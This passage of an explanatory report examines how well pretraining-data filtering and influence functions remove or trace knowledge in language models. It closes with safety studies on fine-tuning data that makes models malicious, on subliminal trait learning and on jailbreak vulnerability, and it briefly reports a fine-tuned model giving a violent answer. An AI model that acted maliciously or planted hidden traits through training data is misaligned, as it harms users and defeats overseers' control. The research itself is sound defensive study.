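BM25, which only compares words, lowered accuracy more than DPR in every case. This may be partly because its matches were longer, so replacing them changed 1.6 to 1.8 times as many tokens. But BM25 also found more relevant documents in a sample judged by GPT-5.

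Many of the matching documents did not contain the answer. GPT-5 labeled between 10% and 61% of the sampled documents as having enough information to answer the question, and between 40% and 92% as being on the same topic, depending on the exam or fact set and the search method. One of the researchers checked a smaller sample and agreed moderately well with GPT-5's labels.

### Why some of the knowledge remained

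None of the search methods brought exam scores down to the baseline, nor did removing pairs of names. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that existing ways of finding relevant documents "do not fully explain an LM's abilities and biases". In early trials, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made very little difference, so the relevant documents that the searches missed probably didn't rank just below the cut-off.

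The researchers suggest several explanations. The model may combine facts from different documents, or learn from text about similar things. It had also been trained on a great deal of text before the part of training that they changed. A model that had already seen Paris and France together many times might have needed only a little more training to get the answer right. This earlier training is the study's main limitation as a guide to filtering, since a developer would remove the matching documents from the whole corpus.

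Other experiments suggest that earlier exposure is not the whole explanation. For the 2025 paper *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, researchers removed every training document that shared a long enough run of tokens with certain passages, then trained models from scratch on the rest. The models could still complete some of the passages word for word.

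In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed all the fine-tuning examples labelled as stating any of 50 facts and retrained a small model. Its accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 percentage points, from about 86%. Removing the same number of examples chosen by BM25 lowered it by 15 points, even though a quarter of the labelled examples remained. These drops are too uncertain to show which selection was better, but the model kept most of the knowledge in both cases.

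The biology blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues flagged a document if it contained any two of the list's terms, so it came closer to removing every mention than to removing particular pairs. That breadth may help explain why their retrained models scored close to chance on the cloze questions.

### Facts from another language

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed facts from an entire corpus in one language while leaving them in another. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. Each question had five possible answers, and the wrong ones were chosen to be plausible.

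They trained separate models on different versions of the Persian text. From one version, they removed every sentence that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer. From another, they removed every sentence that mentioned the subject. From a third, they removed a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an answer. The last two columns divide the facts by whether the same model answered correctly in English.

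| Persian training text | Text removed | Persian accuracy | Facts it knew in English | Facts it did not know in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Subject and answer together removed | 0.6% | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Every mention of the subject removed | 8.5% | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| No Persian training | – | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |

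Training on the complete Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points over the English-only model. Removing sentences that mentioned both subject and answer undid about a third of that gain, and removing all mentions of the subject undid about two-thirds. Removing text at random had no such effect, so the lost facts, rather than the smaller corpus, caused the drop.

The researchers suspect that the model learned some of the facts from neighbouring sentences. An article may name Einstein in one sentence and say in the next that "he" died in Princeton, and a search for both names in the same sentence would miss this. Nadkarni and colleagues avoided that problem by matching whole documents, but they changed only a short stretch of training. Despite their different weaknesses, both studies found that removing pairs left much more knowledge than removing single mentions.

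Some knowledge seemed to transfer from English. After the researchers removed every mention of the subjects, the model answered 39.9% of the questions in Persian when it knew the fact in English, and 24.4% when it didn't. This gap was much smaller in the English-only model, so it probably isn't just due to some facts being easier. Still, most of the facts the model knew in English did not carry over. Oji and colleagues call the transfer limited, and some of what they measured may come from leftover Persian sentences that referred to a subject without naming it.

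Facts transferred much more often when the English corpus mentioned their subjects frequently. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions hardly transferred. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, 46% to 51% of the facts the model knew in English transferred. Facts about Persian culture transferred less than facts about world-famous subjects because the English text rarely mentioned them.

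A list of English terms misses Persian text, so anyone who reads Persian can still ask the model in Persian about what it learned there. The researchers tested transfer only from English to Persian, so we don't know how much of that knowledge would reach a user who asks in English. Specialist knowledge may transfer poorly, because it is rare in any language and rare facts transferred worst in this experiment. But Persian and English have different alphabets and share almost no words, so transfer may be greater between more similar languages. The model was also very small, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

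Translating the list would help, but one translation per term isn't enough. To remove sentences about Einstein and physics, the researchers had to search for ten pairs of Persian terms, combining two forms of "Einstein" with five of "physics".

### Skills and procedures

All these facts have short answers, whereas a dangerous capability may require a person to carry out many steps. There is some evidence that models learn procedures from a wider range of text than they do facts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the 7-billion-parameter model, and for 30% with the 35-billion-parameter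 model. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the 500 most influential documents.

The documents that influenced the models' answers to mathematics questions often showed how to solve that type of problem, for example with a formula or computer code. A document that helped with one question about the slope of a line usually helped with others that used different numbers. A search for the words in a question and its answer would miss many of these documents. But these are estimates of influence, and Ruis and colleagues did not retrain the models without the documents.

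Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without examples of one skill, responding to check. They used only games in which neither king was ever in check, then tested the models on positions in which a player was in check. The models' top-ranked legal reply was the move actually played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on games with checks. But they were worse at distinguishing legal moves from illegal ones. This test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where the move that was legal in one position was illegal in the other. The largest model trained without checks ranked the legal move higher in both positions for 78% of pairs, compared with at least 93% for models trained on ordinary games.

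Much of the skill therefore came from games that contained no example of it. In a related experiment, the researchers kept the checks in the text but did not train the model to predict the replies. Some of the model's remaining ability came from other positions in which a careless move would expose the king. A filter that looks for examples of a skill can miss related text that also teaches it.

Models can also work out information that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), language models trained on separate hints could identify an unnamed city as Paris. Other models saw only the results of individual coin flips and could tell whether the coin was biased. The paper presents this as a possible obstacle to censoring dangerous knowledge, since hints may remain in many documents after a developer removes every explicit statement.

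The rest of the corpus doesn't always make up for missing text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models that predict missing parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the training data. When they removed only some groups of viruses, the models mostly got worse on those groups and not on others. But when they removed all viral proteins, about 77.5% of the largest model's loss in prediction came from a single family, the retroviruses, and mainly from members that infect humans but are not among the pathogens of most concern. The unfiltered model had predicted that family best, so its performance there had the most room to fall. A filter can therefore look effective on the average score for a whole subject even if it changes little for the part that matters most.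 The researchers trained each model only once.

Filtering may also affect long procedures more than single facts. If a task has ten steps and a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the task about 35% of the time. If filtering lowers the chance per step to 70%, the model will succeed less than 3% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a user may be able to correct some mistakes.

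Marosi and Antal cut the share of text about the programming language Rust in a 7-billion-parameter model's training corpus to 3% of its usual level. At the same level of general ability, the filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. When writing whole functions, the filtered model produced code that compiled (could be turned into a runnable program) in 18% of attempts, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. The proportional loss was larger for whole functions than for single terms, but the filtered model could still write some Rust that compiled.

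## Do influence functions find what word statistics miss?

A word list can only flag text that contains its words, and the experiments with single facts suggest that models learn some of what they know from other text. An influence function instead estimates how a trained model's answer would change if the developer removed a particular training example and retrained the model. In small experiments, influence functions have found text that the model needed and that a word search missed. But they have worked better for some grammatical patterns than for facts, and nobody appears to have published a study that uses them to search a full pretraining corpus for hazardous text.

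### The formula

Researchers call retraining without a single example a leave-one-out test. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model alone:

Influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is the training example and q is the query, usually a question with its answer. The other parts are:

- g(z) is the gradient of the example, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. Each number is the rate at which the model's loss on z would rise if that parameter increased slightly.
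- g(q) is the same kind of list for the query. The ᵀ is notation for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.
- H is the Hessian, a square table that describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

Sindlinger and colleagues set out the derivation, which has three main steps:

1. Training has stopped where the average loss is lowest, so the gradients of all n training examples add up to zero.
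2. Removing z upsets this balance. The parameters shift until the remaining gradients cancel out again, and the shift is roughly H⁻¹ g(z) / n.
3. Multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the model's loss on the query.

The formula leaves out the division by n because that factor is the same for every example. A positive score means removing z would make the answer less probable, so z supported it.

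Suppose a model has two parameters, and the query is about the rope that raises a sail. The query's gradient is (1, 2), a page about knots has the gradient (3, 0), and a page about rigging has (0, 1). Without the Hessian, the knots page scores 1 × 3 = 3 and the rigging page scores 2 × 1 = 2. If the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, dividing by the curvature changes the scores to 0.3 and 2, which puts the rigging page first. When the curvature along a parameter is high, the rest of the corpus largely determines that parameter's value, so removing one page would barely change it.

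### Three ways to approximate it

The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 125 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries and take up roughly 62 petabytes. Practical methods therefore replace it with something much smaller. The gradients are also too large to store for every training example, so researchers often compress them with random projections, which approximately preserve the products between them. Even after Chang and colleagues reduced each gradient to 65,536 numbers, the index for their 365 million web passages took up 87 terabytes.

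Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods:

- Gradient similarity ignores curvature and compares the compressed gradients directly.
- TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues introduced, estimates curvature from the gradients themselves. Directions in which many examples have large gradients count for less, as do directions that all the queries share because they use the same sentence template.
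- K-FAC approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. It ignores interactions between layers and assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the error signals that reach it. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces these with two tables of a million entries each.

EK-FAC, which Ruis and colleagues used, refines K-FAC with another pass over the data. When Sindlinger and colleagues compared the two on a smaller sample, EK-FAC raised average precision only from 55.9% to 56.1%.

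In that study, all three methods also scaled the gradients to the same length, so only their direction counted. Without scaling, long documents with large gradients can crowd out relevant ones. In one of Chang and colleagues' comparisons, scaling raised the share of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten results from 11% to 36%. But scaling also gives more weight to a single name in a very short text. Sindlinger and colleagues found many fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." among the top results for facts.

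### Where the theory fails

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train large networks that far, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual remedy adds some upward curvature in every direction, which makes the formula usable but changes what it estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore interprets the score as the finished model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without that sentence.

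Even an exact leave-one-out score can mislead. Two training runs can differ by chance, and the effect of one document among millions may be smaller than that difference. The score can also miss documents that matter only as a group. If just two pages in a corpus explain how to splice wire rope, both could get low scores because removing either one leaves the other, even though removing both would remove the knowledge. This is a serious weakness for filtering, which removes many documents at once.

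Influence functions also estimate a change in loss, and a change in loss doesn't always change whether an answer is right. Ruis and colleagues tested whether influential documents affect accuracy, using a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned for reasoning and reading comprehension. When they removed influential documents from the fine-tuning data and trained the model again, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or by gradient similarity. They did not repeat this test with pretraining data.

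### BM25, the word-based rival

In these studies, the usual alternative to an influence function is BM25, the word-matching search formula. With common settings, a text's score is the sum of this expression over the words of the query:

rarity × 2.2f / (f + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the text. Rarity depends on the number of texts in the collection, N, and the number that contain the word, n:

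rarity = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

If "halyard" appears in 100 of 5,500 texts and "water" in 4,000, their rarities are about 4.0 and 0.3. In a text of average length, one "halyard" adds 4.0 to the score, two add 5.5, and any number adds at most 8.8. BM25 therefore limits the effect of a text that repeats one word many times, while such a text can greatly inflate G².

None of these studies tested a keyness list against influence functions, so BM25 is only a stand-in. BM25 takes its words from the query, while keyness statistics find them by comparing two corpora. But both methods share a basic weakness, which is that a text with none of the chosen words scores zero.

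### Searching for text that researchers had removed

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on training sentences that apparently mattered, since a second model trained without them did worse. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the second model got wrong. Each method ranked about 5 million of the full model's training sentences by influence on each answer, and the researchers counted how many of the top ten contained the grammatical pattern or fact in question.

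Each grammar question was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and the model had to give the correct one a higher probability. Removing sentences with reflexive pronouns from the training text lowered the largest model's accuracy from 75% to 50%, the same as guessing. Removing sentences like "There are few cars" lowered accuracy only from 98% to 91%, perhaps because the filter missed some of them.

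The table shows the average share of the top ten sentences that contained the pattern, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

| Pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | below K-FAC |
| "Which girls ran?" | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | about equal to K-FAC |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | below K-FAC |
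| "The boy hurt himself" | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |

K-FAC was the best influence method for all four patterns, but its precision ranged from 30% to about 86%. The results for "anymore" and similar words come from only 33 questions. The figures for questions like "Which girls ran?" are also uncertain because the filter that defined the right answers was unreliable. In a hand-checked sample, 62% of the sentences it flagged were correct, and it found 62% of the true examples.

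Many of the sentences counted as errors were still relevant. Besides the sentence about the boy who hurt his knee, the methods found negative sentences without "anymore" or a similar word. Those sentences could still help a model learn where such words belong. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain a model without the top-ranked sentences, so these precision figures don't show how much any of those sentences affected the model.

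### Facts were harder to remove and to find

For facts, the researchers used statements such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", each with 5 to 60 possible answers. A model had to choose the right answer for three wordings of the same fact. The researchers considered only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences, which left 601 facts for the openly licensed text and 3,221 for Wikipedia. For every fact the model had learned, they removed the sentences that contained both names. They also removed sentences with only one name, unless that name was very common.

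Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points on the openly licensed text, from 18.8% to 15.1%, and by 3.2 points on Wikipedia, from 20.5% to 17.3%. These small net changes conceal larger ones in both directions:

| Training text | Facts the full model knew | Lost after removal | Newly correct after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text | 113 | 52 | 30 |
| Wikipedia | 659 | 261 | 158 |

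The filtered models therefore got wrong 46% and 40% of the facts that the full models got right. They also got right some facts that the full models got wrong, partly because removing text weakened wrong answers too. For example, a model trained on little text about Warsaw is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the gains and losses may also be due to chance, since the researchers shuffled the sentences differently for each model.

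More than half of the known facts survived the removal, much as Nadkarni and colleagues found when they replaced documents mentioning particular pairs of names. For the facts that did disappear, the influence methods were poor at finding the removed sentences. In the openly licensed text, at most 35% of the top ten sentences contained both names, and in Wikipedia at most 26% did. These rates are still far better than chance, because sentences about any one fact are a tiny part of a 5-million-sentence sample.

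TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences contained only one of the two names. Such sentences may have a real effect, because training on a sentence with "Paris" or "France" often makes the model more likely to predict either word, whether or not the sentence connects them.

### How the ranking changed BM25's results

BM25's perfect score for reflexives and its poor score for facts both depend on how Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the sentences. For their main results, they used the difference between a sentence's influence on the correct statement and its influence on an incorrect one:

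Contrast = Influence(z, correct statement) − Influence(z, incorrect statement)

The researchers calculated the BM25 ranking in the same way. Only the country differs between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", so "Paris" cancels out. BM25 then ranks a sentence about French football about as highly as one that says where Paris is. When the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, "Paris" counted again and BM25 did substantially better.

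The same cancellation helped BM25 with reflexives. Subtracting the score for "The boy hurt herself" from the score for "The boy hurt himself" leaves a search for "himself". The researchers had also identified reflexive sentences by their word forms, so any sentence with "himself" counted as correct. So a word search works perfectly when a particular word defines the target, but that would be true of very few dangerous capabilities.

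The influence methods gave similar results with either ranking for facts, but they needed the contrast for reflexives and words like "anymore". The contrast requires a wrong answer that differs from the right one only in the property under study, and researchers often don't have one outside a carefully designed test.

### Stating a fact and changing the model

Chang and colleagues ranked text by the correct statement alone, and BM25 was clearly better than TrackStar at finding text that stated a fact. They searched the Wikipedia sentences first, then all the web passages on which they had trained their 8-billion-parameter model. They also measured the effect of one extra training step on each of the top ten results:

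| Text searched | Measure | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten | 77.3% | 49.6% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Average rise in probability | 0.41% | 0.90% |
| Web passages | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Web passages | Average rise in probability | 0.83% | 2.11% |

TrackStar's results had more than twice the effect of BM25's. However, the extra training step favors TrackStar, because it changes the model according to the gradient of the chosen text, and TrackStar's score comes close to predicting how that change affects the answer. Removing the text and retraining would be a fairer comparison, but Chang and colleagues considered that impractical at this scale.

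Some of TrackStar's results were noise. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about games and comics. The method was also less likely to find supporting passages for the most common facts than for moderately common ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned the most common facts early, so its gradients for them were small by the end of training. An influence score computed from a finished model can therefore miss text the model learned from much earlier in training.

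An older method, TRAK, shows why small tests can mislead. When Chang and colleagues tested it with 300 distracting sentences per fact, it scored 0.401 on a measure where 1 means that a supporting sentence always ranks first. When it searched all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001.

Ruis and colleagues worked with larger models, but calculating influence for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining, so they processed 80 questions together for each model and searched only a sample of the training documents. Some of the influential documents that answered factual questions were in Spanish or Portuguese. A BM25 search with an English question would miss most text in those languages.

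The influential documents for mathematical questions rarely contained the answers, even when parts of those answers were in the sample. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents that contained the result of a step in the calculation but ranked below the top 500. Stack Exchange pages were about ten times as common among the most influential documents for mathematical questions as in the training data generally.

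The models may instead have relied on rare documents that were not in the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant to the questions.

### Removing what the filter missed

Dai and colleagues ran the removal test that these studies lacked, though only for grammar and with small models. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they used handwritten rules to set aside the sentences that contained it. They then trained new models without the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus.

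This removed text that a filter for the pattern would have kept. For every pattern and all five models, accuracy fell further than after removing the same number of random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies. The average extra loss per pattern ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences that BM25 had chosen for their similarity to the test vocabulary reduced accuracy less.

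For five common patterns, the researchers also removed 60,000 sentences that did contain the pattern, and this did less damage too. These were a random sample of the direct examples, so many others remained. Still, when the researchers ranked the whole corpus, direct examples made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any pattern.

The influential sentences tended to resemble the test questions more in grammatical structure than in vocabulary. One test sentence was about patients who "didn't investigate themselves", with a long clause between "patients" and the verb. An influential sentence for this pattern was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive pronoun but no such clause. Removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3.

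This is the best evidence that influence functions can find text that a model needs and a word search misses. It is weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge, because grammar depends on structure and BM25 compares only words. A specialist subject has a distinctive vocabulary, so a word search should do better there.

Some of the 60,000 sentences may also have been direct examples that the rules missed, since the researchers did not check them by hand. The largest losses were mostly on patterns the models had barely learned, where removing text may have changed only their preference for the test's wording. The test sentences also came from the same templates as those used to calculate influence. Still, the effect appeared in all 75 combinations of pattern and model, which is hard to attribute to chance.

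### Influence on a concept instead of an answer

An influence score for a single answer reflects everything in that answer, including its wording and incidental details. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a direction inside the model that represents a concept. For example, a direction for malice can be found by comparing the model's internal activity when it writes malicious and ordinary text. The formula becomes:

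Influence(z, concept) = g(concept)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(concept) is the gradient of the concept's activation, so the score estimates how the training example affects the concept's strength in the model.

In one example, a fine-tuned model gave a violent answer to a question about revenge and also mentioned privacy and free-speech laws. The ordinary influence function linked the answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the concept version linked it to text about crime, oppression and conspiracy theories.

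Kowal and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuning data in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. Training on such data can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. The concept version reduced malicious behaviour more than the ordinary influence function on all four datasets.

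It took as long as the ordinary method, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the time to calculate the curvature. At that rate, the 410 million documents in the *Deep Ignorance* corpus would take about 15 years on the same equipment. A much simpler version, which ignores curvature and only measures how strongly each text activates the concept, took 57 seconds.

This version scores the text itself rather than the text's effect on the model, so it is no longer really an influence function. The token classifier that Rathi and Radford built from a model's internal representations does much the same. On a real collection of conversations, this version worked better than the more elaborate methods. A model trained on the 5% of conversations it ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and scored 0.8 out of 100 for malice, compared with 2.3 for the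 model trained on all of them.

But the simple version sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mathematical mistakes. Wrong arithmetic doesn't look malicious, though training on it can make a model behave maliciously. The gradient-based methods did better because they estimate how an example changes the model. The extra computation therefore seems most useful when harmful training text doesn't resemble the harm it causes.

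### Attempts on hazardous knowledge

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic named influence functions as a possible way to find the pretraining examples that contribute most to harmful capabilities. The closest published attempt is a case study in *Bergson* (2026), a paper about a software library for calculating influence. The case study used the proxy knowledge in WMDP.

The researchers took a *Deep Ignorance* model trained on heavily filtered text and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from WMDP's forget set, to teach it the missing biology. They then used MAGIC to estimate how much each token had contributed to the model's performance on the robust biology questions. MAGIC is a more demanding method that follows an example's effect through the steps of training instead of assuming that training has reached a minimum.

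Removing the 10% of tokens with the most influence and repeating the fine-tuning raised the model's loss on the questions by 0.062. Removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003, so the method clearly found tokens that mattered more than average. But the effect was small. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.062 lowers the typical probability of the right answer by about 6%, for example from 50% to 47%.

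The search was also much easier than one through a pretraining corpus, because most of the text was already known to be about the subject. The case study compared the method only with random removal, so it doesn't show whether a word list or a classifier would have chosen equally important tokens.

Other safety researchers have applied these methods to harmful behaviour learned in fine-tuning. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) removed the 20% of examples in a large fine-tuning dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses. Many of the removed examples looked harmless. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated jailbreak, a better result than filtering with a language model's judgements. In one setting of *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, removing 30 examples chosen by a gradient-based method made a model safer than removing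 30 chosen by a trained safety classifier.

Results are less consistent when the harmful text has no visible connection to the behaviour. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) studied models that pick up a trait from apparently unrelated data. Removing tokens chosen by EK-FAC prevented a significant part of the effect, but the other influence methods they tried helped little. For every method, removing whole examples worked less well than removing tokens.

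All of these experiments used fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than a pretraining corpus. To search a pretraining corpus, a developer would first need a model that had learned the hazardous knowledge, and would then have to train another without the text the search found. Using a small model could reduce the compute this takes, and Dai and colleagues cite evidence that training data affects small and large models in similar ways. But they also cite evidence that the most influential text for larger models shares fewer words with the query. A small model may also not know the answers, as Sindlinger and colleagues found with most of their facts, in which case there is no knowledge to trace.
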